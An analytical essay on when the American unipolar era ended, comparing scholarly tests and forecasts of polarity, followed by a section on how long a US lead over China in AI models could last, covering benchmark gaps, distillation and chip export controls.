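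By the following summer Rubio sounded less resigned. In *Statement before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, Rubio (2026) said that "America should lead the world" and called the United States "the most powerful country on Earth". He added that American leadership should always serve American interests, and that cooperation on those interests was "not optional" for governments in the hemisphere.

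It is hard to tell how freely the United States chose this. The White House wrote that earlier leaders had pursued an "impossible" goal and overestimated what the country could pay for, and it described the American and Chinese economies as "near-peers". If the United States is stepping back because China has caught up, its retreat is a result of the change in power, not the cause. But the United States spent 3.1 percent of its GDP on defence in 2025, compared with 5.4 percent in 1990, when Krauthammer thought the burden was light. It could afford to do more, so at least part of the retreat is a choice.

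### What the allies did

America's allies gave way to Trump repeatedly in 2025. *The Decline of American Hard Power?* (Joyce, 2026) describes "embarrassing capitulations", including the European Union's acceptance of an unfavourable trade deal. NATO's members also promised to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and related needs. A government that had lost its influence could not have obtained these concessions.

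It obtained them partly by threatening to withdraw its protection, which gives allies a reason to rely on that protection less. Stephen Walt, a realist at Harvard, calls the approach "predatory hegemony" and wrote that it "contains the seeds of its own destruction", in a passage from a February 2026 article that Fudan University reproduced on its website. The allies may be gradually becoming more independent, as Kausikan predicted in 2023. The Lowy Institute's *China as a future hegemon* gives a reason to expect this to be slow in Asia, where countries that fear China are unlikely to end their security ties with Washington themselves.

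### The summit in Beijing

Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and created two boards to manage trade and investment. China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year. The White House did not mention Taiwan.

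The Chinese government described the same meeting differently. In its version, according to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Xi called Taiwan the "most important issue" between the countries, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained that stability meant keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests". The White House also reported agreement that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own, but the Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

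Some observers saw the summit as an admission of parity. Xi asked whether the two countries could escape the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. Trump then wrote online that Xi had "very elegantly" referred to the United States as perhaps a declining nation. According to Good Morning America, Trump insisted that Xi meant the country under Joe Biden. New Kerala (2026) reported that after leaving China, Trump called a planned weapons sale to Taiwan a "negotiating chip". Of everything that came out of the summit, that remark best supports the claim that the United States is giving something up, because Trump was treating a partner's defence as something to trade.

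Liu doubts that the United States and China are about to run the world together. Liu thinks China wants the status of a co-leader without the burdens, and is neither willing nor able to replace the United States as a provider of security.

Treating a rival as an equal is also weak evidence of when it became one. In 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement of principles basing relations between their countries on equality. By then the Soviet Union had been a pole for more than twenty years. If the Beijing summit marked China's arrival as a second pole, China had probably become one well before 2026.

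### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran's responses included obstructing the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. By May, Trump and Xi were both calling for the strait to reopen, according to the White House.

Trump says the war proved the United States has the "strongest military on earth, by far" (*GB News' Donald Trump hits back after Xi Jinping claims US is 'declining nation'*). The claim has some merit. No other country could have carried out a bombing campaign of that size thousands of miles from home, and Monteiro's definition of a great power depends on this ability. China depends on Gulf oil far more than the United States does, yet it did not send a force to reopen the strait.

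Others think the war showed how little such strength achieves. Shou Huisheng, a Chinese specialist on the Middle East writing in China-US Focus (2026), concluded in May that the United States could "neither prevail nor fully withdraw", and that its European allies had made clear they would not take part. Kagan, who has argued for American primacy for decades, told Czin and Hass (2026), in *Will China replace America on the world stage?*, that the United States had "no answer" to the problem of the strait and that Iran would probably come out of the war more confident.

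Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *America, China and the Middle East* reports that some analysts see a possible "Suez moment" for the United States. In 1956 Britain and France, with Israel, attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. They had to withdraw when the United States refused to support the pound. The episode showed that Britain could no longer fight a war that a stronger ally opposed. Nothing comparable happened to the United States in 2026, because there was no stronger state to stop it.

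The strait looks more like one of Posen's contested zones, which cheap drones and missiles have made more dangerous since he wrote. Iran's success there has reduced American influence, because keeping sea lanes open was one of the main services the United States provided to other countries, but Iran is no closer to being a pole.

The war affects unipolarity mostly through the weapons it used up. Kagan said that it had depleted American stocks and left the western Pacific "sort of bare", which he thought gave China more reason to move against Taiwan. Factories can replace missiles, although the most advanced types take years. The shortage temporarily reduces the American lead over China without changing either country's underlying economic strength.

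### The Chinese debate

Chinese scholars have long distinguished American influence from American power. Official and semi-official writers covered in "Chinese Views of U.S. Decline" (*China Leadership Monitor*) held that the United States was weakening its own influence by clinging to its dominant position, but that its power remained unrivalled.

Da Wei, who directs a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, made a similar distinction in June 2026. He told a seminar in Beijing that America was ending its "global institutional hegemony" by choice, and that this hegemony was unlikely to return because the world was turning from liberalism towards nationalism. Yang (2026) reports in *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?* that Da did not think American national power was declining. The United States was still leading, but through coercion and deals instead of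 institutions.

Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, is less sure that American power is intact. *American Power* (Wu 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment in September, describes a renewed debate among Chinese strategists about whether American hegemony is in "irreversible decay". Wu proposes to answer the question by looking separately at how fast American power is growing, how far it exceeds China's, and how much influence it gives the United States over the rest of the world.

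Wu argues that American growth has lost momentum. The American share of world GDP peaked at over 30 percent after the Cold War and had dropped below 25 percent by 2008. Wu expects artificial intelligence to drive the next round of growth and thinks America's lead in the technology could bring it large gains. But he finds that the returns have not yet matched the investment, and reports that some Chinese scholars expect a bubble to burst first, as the internet bubble did. He also points to old infrastructure, scarce electricity, uncompetitive factories, and damage to the dollar from debt and sanctions. He says American soft power peaked around the turn of the century.

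The GDP figures are less discouraging than Wu suggests, because America's share has since recovered and is now higher than at the point he uses to show decline. His other causes differ in how easily a government could reverse them. A new president could lift tariffs and use financial sanctions less often. Building power stations and shipyards would take a decade or more, and no American policy would take away China's knowledge of how to make batteries and solar panels.

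In an interview two months earlier, *Wu Xinbo on why Trump's 'America first' foreign policy may be driving China's rise* (Chen and Cai, 2026), Wu described Trump's policy as a return to "pragmatic realism". He thought the administration was looking for a more suitable place for the United States in a multipolar world. On this reading, the retreat is an adjustment to lost power, whereas Da thinks the United States is dismantling a position it could have kept.

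Other Chinese scholars warn against expecting too much from American decline. Zheng Yongnian argued in July that the dollar and the American lead in new technologies would make the United States hard to supplant (Chen 2026, *Don't assume US decline will lead to its fall, warns Chinese scholar*). Xi's own view is unclear. Asia Society's *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* raises the possibility that he talks about Western decline mainly to strengthen support for the Communist Party at home.

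### From lost leadership to new poles

A loss of hegemony could still end unipolarity eventually. For decades American protection gave Japan and Germany little reason to turn their wealth into military power, and Kagan now expects both to become great powers if the United States withdraws that protection. Waltz had also expected them to become great powers, but because of their economic strength.

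Germany and Japan are both far from Lind's threshold of 23 percent of American military spending. To reach it in 2025, Germany would have had to spend about 4.3 percent of its GDP and Japan about 5 percent. Japan spends less than a third of that. Both could do it, but voters would have to feel very exposed to pay for it, and the forces would take years to build.

American budget cuts would have a faster effect. If the United States cut its military spending from $954 billion to $700 billion, China's current spending would rise from 35 percent of the American level to 48 percent, the median for past great powers. Such a cut would fully count as giving up the position. So far, however, the United States is increasing its spending, and Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

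### Whether a later government could take the role back

The United States has refused this role before. After the First World War it stayed out of the League of Nations and kept a small army, although it had the world's largest economy. Twenty years later it entered the Second World War, and within a few years it had the most powerful forces in the world. Britain, by contrast, announced in 1968 that it would withdraw its forces from bases east of Suez, and it never returned on anything like the same scale because it could no longer afford to. These cases suggest that a country can resume a role it has abandoned as long as it still has the resources.

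Even if the United States decides to return to a position it gave up, it needs partners who want it back. American forces left their large bases in the Philippines in 1992, after the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty. More than twenty years passed before the two governments agreed on renewed access in 2014. They extended it to nine sites in 2023. Chinese pressure in the South China Sea did much to change Filipino minds.

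Kagan accepts that American attitudes have moved in waves, and says he had begun to see support for an active role rising again before Trump returned. But he thinks anyone expecting a "snapback" in 2029 is deluded. He sees strong isolationist movements in both parties, and he thinks the tariffs will be hard to remove once businesses depend on them. A new president trying to reverse course would get little help from public opinion. In a national poll by Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026), most Americans believed their country was losing power and influence, and nearly two-thirds thought China was already its equal or stronger.

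Allies would also know that American policy could change again four years later, so they would probably welcome American troops and guarantees but keep the larger armies they had built in the meantime. A president who wanted to lead could recover a good deal of influence, but allies would need the United States less than they did in 2024.

The balance with China would be harder to restore. When the United States ended its interwar withdrawal, no other economy was close to its size. An American government that took office in 2029 would face a China whose GDP at purchasing power parity was already a third larger than America's in 2025, and whose forces had kept growing during the American absence.

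## How the answers compare and how the forecasts did

Counted from the Soviet collapse in December 1991, the unipolar period lasted just under seventeen years if the 2008 financial crisis ended it, or thirty-five years so far if it hasn't ended.

| Answer | End date | Length from 1991 | Test of polarity | Strongest evidence | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | 2008 | 17 years | Whether the leader can still pay for its role | Federal debt doubled as a share of GDP in five years | America's share of world GDP has since recovered, and foreign banks relied on the Federal Reserve |
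| Russia's wars | 2008, 2014 or 2022 | 17, 22 or 30 years | Whether others defy the leader | Russia took territory by force, and the United States did not fight | Weak states have often defied superpowers near home |
| China's growth | About 2013 (range 2008–2014) | 22 years (17–23) | Threshold | China passed both the economic and the military threshold | The thresholds rest on a disputed list of great powers |
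| American choice | 2025 | 33 years | Whether the leader still wants to lead | The 2025 strategy disowned global domination | The United States kept its resources and is raising military spending |
| Not yet | None | 35 years so far | Gap | No other state can fight a major war far from home | The Soviet Union would barely have passed this test |

The crisis, Russia's wars and the American retreat are mostly evidence about influence, or about how willing a government was to use its power. They can date a loss of American leadership, but not the arrival of a second pole if polarity is a count of states with enough resources. On that definition, the serious answers to when unipolarity ended are about 2013 and "not yet".

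Brooks objected to the 2008 date on similar grounds. In an exchange published by the Cato Institute, he argued that the crisis left America with an enormous lead and that "relative power shifts slowly". He was right that one bad year could not end unipolarity. But relative power did not shift slowly over the next five years, as China's GDP at market exchange rates rose from about a third of America's in 2008 to more than half in 2013.

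### What the choice of test decides

China can look like a minor challenger or a near match for the Soviet Union, depending only on the prices used to measure its economy. Ikenberry and colleagues gave the major powers' shares of the world economy at both market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) in the article that called the world clearly unipolar. China's economy was 20 percent as large as America's at market rates in 2006, but 43 percent as large on a World Bank PPP estimate for 2005, close to the Soviet peak of 44 percent. China was still not a second pole by Lind's test, because it was too poor per person and spent less than a tenth as much on its military as the United States did.

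Scholars who look only at military strength don't agree on the number of great powers either. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* finds that the world is still unipolar, because only the United States can project power globally and China's rise remains regional. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, an article in the same journal, counts three great powers: China, Russia and the United States. It treats wealth and population as inputs to power rather than power itself, and considers navies only where they matter to the balance in question. Whether Russia counts as a pole depends on whether a pole must be able to fight far away or only needs a large army and arsenal at home.

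Some factual disputes would remain even if everyone adopted Lind's thresholds and the same prices. The size of China's economy is uncertain because the official figures may overstate its growth. It is also unclear how much China's military budget buys, with price-adjusted estimates running from under half of the American level to about three-quarters. A proper survey of what soldiers, ships and missiles cost in China would narrow that range a good deal.

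People who prefer the gap test still have to settle how long a rich country needs to build forces with global reach. China took about a decade to replace its Russian jet engines, but its nuclear submarines are still noisy. If the next generation is quiet, the barrier Brooks and Wohlforth describe is lower than they thought.

### Scoring the forecasts

In the next table, "short" means unipolarity outlasted the forecast by that many years, and "long" means it ended that many years sooner than forecast. Layne's 1997 forecast of about 2007 falls inside his earlier range, so the two share a row. The Russian column uses 2014.

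| Forecast | Crisis, 2008 | Russia, 2014 | China, 2013 | American choice, 2025 | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne, 1993 and 1997: 2000–2010 | Right | 4 short | 3 short | 15 short | At least 16 short |
| Huntington, 1999: multipolar by 2009–2019 | 1 long | Right | Right date, but two poles | 6 short | At least 7 short |
| Waltz, 1993: 2003–2013 | Right | 1 short | Right | 12 short | At least 13 short |
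| Waltz, 2000: 2010–2020 | 2 long | Right | Right | 5 short | At least 6 short |
| Krauthammer, 1990: 2015–2030 | 7 long | 1 long | 2 long | Right | Open until 2030 |
| Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002: 2027 at the earliest | 19 long | 13 long | 14 long | Not tested, since no challenger ended it | Open |
| Krauthammer, 2002: after 2030 | 22 long | 16 long | 17 long | Allowed for | Open |
| Wohlforth, 1999: 2033–2037 | 25 long | 19 long | 20 long | Condition not met | Open |
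| Bell, 1999: 2039 at the earliest | 31 long | 25 long | 26 long | 14 long | Open |

Waltz's forecasts and Krauthammer's 1990 forecast fit the most proposed dates for the end of unipolarity. In 1993 Waltz wrote that China, Japan, and Germany or a West European state might become great powers in ten to twenty years, a range that includes both 2008 and 2013. The range from his 2000 forecast includes 2013 and 2014. Krauthammer's range includes 2025 and 2019, the year Yan gives for the start of a bipolar world, but narrowly misses 2013 and 2014. Some of this is luck, since Krauthammer's range was fifteen years wide and Waltz's two ranges together cover seventeen years. Waltz's second range is also a loose reading of his phrase "in the not very long run".

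Layne's forecast is correct only if the unipolar period ended in 2008. Treating the war in Georgia as the end of the period also gives that date, as does measuring both China's economy and its military budget at PPP. Layne withdrew the forecast in 2006, but in 2012 he dated the end of the period to 2008, which would make the forecast correct.

Bell's forecast can be right only if unipolarity hasn't ended. Krauthammer's later forecast and Wohlforth's could also be right if it ended because the United States squandered its position, a possibility both men raised. If unipolarity hasn't ended, all the forecasts of a long period are still open. Brooks and Wohlforth's can be settled in 2027, when its minimum period ends, but the others can't be settled before the 2030s.

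It is fairer to score a forecast by its author's own standard. Krauthammer expected other powers to equal the United States. No country has done so in all the ways he had in mind, so his forecast remains open until 2030, regardless of Lind's thresholds. Waltz expected only new great powers, a lower standard that China met within both of his ranges. Bell expected China to need until 2044 to match American forces, and China is not obviously ahead of that schedule, since its military budget is a third of America's.

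Monteiro's forecast gave a condition instead of a date, and it has done rather badly. He expected China to stay out of military competition as long as the United States accommodated its growth. But Chinese military spending had already been rising for more than twenty years when Washington began seriously restricting Chinese technology in the late 2010s. Monteiro could answer that most of the forces this spending paid for were meant for use near China, not to compete for global power.

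### Right dates and wrong reasons

If China's rise marks the end of unipolarity, Waltz got the date about right, but much of his reasoning failed. He expected states to balance against the United States, and named Japan and Germany as likely great powers alongside China. No balancing coalition formed. A critic of Brooks and Wohlforth's policy advice, writing in *World Out of Balance* (2011), a journal's special issue on their book, accepted that there was little evidence of powerful states trying to overthrow the unipolar system. Russia and China have since moved closer but have not formed an alliance.

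The forecasts failed most clearly on Japan, which by Lind's threshold has had a great-power economy for more than fifty years but has never built military forces to match.

Waltz was right on one important point, that China could keep growing fast. Layne also cited uneven growth as a reason to expect new great powers. But uneven growth is not specific to balance-of-power theory. Wohlforth relied on it too, because he thought a new pole could arise through growth but not through an alliance. If China is now a pole, Wohlforth described how it would become one better than Waltz did, but he got the date wrong by about twenty years.

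In 2002 he and Brooks wrote that China would not be rich for at least a generation, and it still isn't, with GDP per person at PPP only a third of America's in 2025. His mistake was to assume that China had to be rich to pass the threshold. It didn't, because it has four times as many people as America, and its composite score is now well above the median for past great powers.

Some theorists have tried to rescue balance-of-power theory by weakening it. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory* (2009), a blog post on a review of four books, concluded that the stronger versions could not survive the evidence. A weak version might survive by allowing that states may try to balance without producing a balance. That version is easier to defend, but nobody could use it to forecast when a unipolar period will end.

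### One-power systems in history

If the American unipolar period ended in 2013, it was short by the standards of modern Europe and the Cold War. Bipolarity lasted about forty-five years, roughly twice as long, and Europe had several great powers for centuries before that. In Layne's French and British precedents, the leading state led for about fifty years. If the world is still unipolar, the period would have to last until about 2036 to match the length of the Cold War.

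Modern Europe may be a poor standard, though. Waltz and most other theorists based their expectations on it, and Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested whether those expectations held elsewhere in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. The nine authors studied systems spanning more than two thousand years. According to the companion book, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), the eight case studies include the Assyrian empire and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, and China before its unification in 221 BC. Others cover the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

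The editors tested two claims separately: that states respond to a threatening power by balancing against it, and that the usual result is a system with at least two poles. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that might dominate the whole system, so a king who allied with Assyria against a local enemy was not balancing. When one state dominated most of a system politically and militarily, they classed the system as a hierarchy, even if some neighbours stayed free. Rome's system was a hierarchy by this rule, although Rome never conquered Parthia.

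Wohlforth and his co-authors report that the usual outcome was "hegemony, not balance". One of their explanations is the same one Wohlforth had given for the absence of a coalition against the United States: each threatened state would rather leave the balancing to others. Threatened states were also often unsure which of several strong powers was the real danger, and aspiring conquerors bribed and divided their opponents. Rulers who tried to copy a stronger rival's reforms met resistance from powerful people at home. The entry of new states from outside the system helped most to preserve a balance. Wohlforth had a stake in this result because he had argued since 1999 that balancing would not end American primacy, but his co-authors came from several schools of thought.

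Their study is strong evidence against the idea that a balance of power always returns. It is weaker evidence about how long unipolarity lasts, because they defined hegemony as effective control of other states' foreign policy, which the United States never had over China or Russia.

David Wilkinson, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, separated the two conditions. In *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850* (1999), he classified East Asia at twenty-five-year intervals using seven categories, from no great powers to a single empire. His category of unipolarity without hegemony fits the period after 1991 well. In such a system, the one great power lacks "the influence to match its capability", and other states don't obey it or pay it tribute.

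The clearest early example in his account is the Chou (or Zhou) kingdom of northern China. It dominated its neighbours from at least 1025 BC until 841 BC, when nobles overthrew a king who was trying to centralise power. After that it could no longer command its southern vassals, but it remained the only great power. This unipolarity without hegemony lasted about seventy years, until an alliance of peoples from the northern frontier captured the capital and killed the king in 771 BC. A brief period of many small city-states followed, and by 725 BC Wilkinson counts nine great powers.

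Chou remained the only great power for about seventy years after it lost its influence. A state can therefore keep that position long after others stop following it, which is a reason not to treat the American retreat of 2025 as the end of unipolarity.

Wilkinson found that no single distribution of power was normal in East Asia, where different distributions each prevailed for long periods. In *The Polarity Structure of the Central World System/Civilization, 1500-700 BC*, Wilkinson (2002) coded the Near East at ten-year intervals and found that multipolar and unipolar systems were the most common. By this coding, unipolarity is not unusual. Monteiro, who counts a system as unipolar only if its states are legally equal, considers the American case unique.

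The East Asian record has only one reading every twenty-five years, so it can also miss short unipolar periods. A ten-year period would fall between two readings more often than not, and even a twenty-two-year one could be missed. The recorded periods are therefore longer on average than the ones that occurred, which makes a modern period of twenty or thirty years look shorter by comparison than it should.

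There are better reasons to be careful with the ancient cases. In agricultural societies, power came mostly from land, and a state that conquered its neighbours could add their strength to its own. The United States did not annex its rivals, and nuclear weapons would have stopped it from trying. China could grow for decades without first defeating the United States, and much faster than any agricultural economy could.

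Another difference could make a modern lead last longer. New powers from the edge of the system, such as the frontier peoples who attacked Chou, often broke up an established order. A global system has no edge, so any challenger has to come from among states that the others are already watching. The ancient record is a poor guide to how many years a lead will last, but it is still a fair guide to how rarely threatened states combine in time, because the difficulties of forming a coalition have not changed much.

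### How much one case can support

Monteiro wrote in 2011 that the unipolar era was too short to test theories about how such systems work. He added that the United States had followed a strategy of dominance throughout, so nobody could observe what happens when the leader disengages. Two years of partial US retreat have added little evidence. There are also few studies of what comes after unipolarity, as Kopalyan noted in *After Polarity* (2014).

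One case provides little information about how long unipolar periods last on average. Suppose that they end at random, with the same chance every year. A single period of twenty-two years is then compatible, at the 95 percent level, with an average length anywhere from 6 years to about 870. If the period is still going after thirty-five years, the same reasoning rules out only averages below about twelve years. Even the assumption of a constant chance is generous, because the chance presumably rises as a challenger catches up.

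A single case can refute a claim that something always happens. Japan refutes the claim that rich countries soon arm like great powers. The thirty-five years since 1991 refute the claim that other states quickly combine against a dominant one, and the historical cases also count against it.

The American case also supports some weaker findings about how a lead is lost. The United States lost different parts of its lead at different speeds. China's economy met Lind's threshold about five years before its military budget did, and China still can't fight a large war on another continent. The original size of the lead was a poor guide to how long it would last, because the gap in growth rates mattered more. This last finding is based on only one challenger, whose economy grew faster and for longer than any other large economy on record.

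## How long a lead in AI could last

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has compared a lasting lead in AI with the American position after the Soviet collapse. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed that democracies form a coalition to build powerful AI first. He wrote that the democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", and that in the best case this could lead to an "eternal 1991". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this passage.

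The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot would be a share of the benefits for countries that supported its strategy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. North (2025) doubts that better AI would give democracies so much control, because hostile governments could do a great deal of damage with worse AI. Weaker forces can likewise do serious damage to stronger ones in what Posen called contested zones.

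### Amodei's two worlds

Amodei made the argument more specific in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at a lower cost. He observed that AI models improve steadily as developers use more computing power to train them. He estimated that better methods also cut the cost of reaching any given level of ability by a factor of about four each year. Companies spend the savings on training better models, so they keep needing more chips. He expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

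American companies would have those chips, but China might not. If China did get them, both countries would have powerful AI, in what he called a bipolar world. If it didn't, the world would be unipolar, at least temporarily. He thought it unclear whether this would last, but a temporary lead might become a durable one because AI can help build better AI.

Amodei judges whether the world is unipolar by a single technology, AI, whereas the theorists of unipolarity require a state to be strong in many areas. He expects AI to matter so much that other kinds of power will follow from it. But he thinks China might pull ahead even if its models were only as good as American ones, because it has a larger industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses.

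His company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the export controls he recommends. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that the word "eternal" makes a contested outcome sound permanent. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the whole strategy as "fundamentally flawed", mainly because nobody yet knows how to control such systems and a country that lost control of its AI would gain nothing from having built it first.

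### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released fourteen months earlier. Epoch combines many benchmark tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates for each day how long ago the best American model matched the best Chinese model's current score. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

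For 2026, Epoch AI puts the average lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, at four months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a reasonable guide to the gap between the United States and China. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took roughly eight months to make that advance, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

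The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together, then compares the American and Chinese trends over time. On its scale, the strongest American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

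DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The estimates differ because they use different tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, where both scored above 95 percent. On a software test that CAISI had not published, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions end up in the training data.

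The choice of index makes a similar difference to the estimates for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst who writes as scaling01 (2026) calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 is good at, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index.

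| Measure | Models compared | Date | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best American and Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best closed and open-weight models | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| US government tests | DeepSeek V4 and the American frontier | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Developer's own tests | DeepSeek V4 and the American frontier | April 2026 | 2 months |
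| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months, or 2.9 from trend lines |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months, or 6.1 from trend lines |

Some organisations give the gap as a percentage instead. According to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. Stanford takes its figures from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The top models have ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. Users therefore notice little difference in ordinary conversations, but the percentage doesn't measure how long China would take to catch up on hard problems.

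Bloomberg Intelligence reported a 6 percent gap between US and Chinese AI in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent. Such gaps tend to shrink as models approach full marks on a test, even if the leader is still improving on harder tasks.

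Cyberattacks are one area where the American lead is large. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, the best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier and weaker Chinese model, was about as good at cyber tasks as an American model from February 2026. A follower can therefore be only a few months behind and still lack an important ability that the leader has.

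The lead measured in months has shrunk since the spring of 2024, but the lead in ability may have shrunk less. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. About seven months of progress now covers as much ground as fourteen months did before. The commentator thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was six months behind and added that "the months are denser now".

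All these figures compare models that companies have announced. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of its Mythos Preview model since 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is larger than the lead measured from announced models.

Neither of Amodei's two worlds has quite arrived. Chinese models are good enough that the United States has no monopoly, but they still trail the best American ones. As with national power, the number of AI powers depends on the test used. A country seven months behind would probably count as a second AI power under a threshold test, but there might still be only one under a gap test.

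### What shortens a lead

Leaders and followers can both learn from what the other publishes. Amodei expected American companies to adopt the efficiency methods that DeepSeek had described in its papers. But secrecy doesn't prevent copying. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Knowing that the approach worked still gave DeepSeek much of what it needed, and four months later it released R1, which achieved similar results.

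Amodei attributes R1 to how cheap the new kind of training still was. Spending a million dollars on it instead of a hundred thousand brought large gains, so several companies could afford to keep up. He expected this to end as the cost rose to hundreds of millions or billions. If he is right, a lead is easiest to close just after somebody invents a new method, and harder once progress requires heavy spending.

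Followers can also train their models on the answers of better ones, which is called distillation. According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly traced such attempts to Chinese developers, though nobody outside the companies knows how much they help. A company can't distill a model it has no access to, so it always starts after the leader, and it can learn only from the answers that model gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak cyber results. The public versions of American models have safeguards against cyber work, so a company copying their answers would find few examples of it.

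Espionage could close the gap much faster. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who steals the file and has suitable chips can run it. The Gillis found that stolen plans for a stealth fighter are much less useful. A thief would still have to learn how to train the next model, so the lead might shrink almost to zero after a single theft and then grow again.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2025 the Chinese company Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a prominent researcher, from OpenAI. A researcher who moves knows which experiments failed, and the new employer saves time and computing power by not repeating them.

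### What lengthens it

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. How much the restrictions lengthen the lead depends on how quickly better methods make up for missing chips. Amodei estimates that the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a company with half as many chips as its rival would reach the same level about six months later, and a company with a third as many would take about nine and a half months. Either would need less time if its own supply of chips was growing.

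These results fit Amodei's estimates. He guessed that the large American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and judged that DeepSeek's model matched American models seven to ten months older.

The difference in computing power between whole countries is much larger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts the American advantage at about ten to one and argues that it has not produced a lasting lead in ability, because efficiency is improving so fast. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold advantage should give a lead of about twenty months. The observed lead is much shorter, probably in part because American companies divide their chips among several competing projects and use many of them to serve customers. The United States could therefore lengthen its lead by concentrating more of its chips on training and research.

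Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting American chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) said that another Chinese company, Z.AI, had delayed its GLM-5.5 model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation harder.

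Longer intervals between releases increase the lag even if each new model is as good as expected, because a developer falls further behind every day until its next release. Releasing every six months adds three months to the average lag, and releasing every year adds six. China has several strong developers with different schedules, so the national gap would grow by less. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months.

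It is too early to know whether these forecasts are right. The controls also depend on American politics. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much better chip than those it could then legally sell there. And the longer the controls last, the more reason China has to develop its own chips, though in 2025 Amodei thought Chinese chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon".

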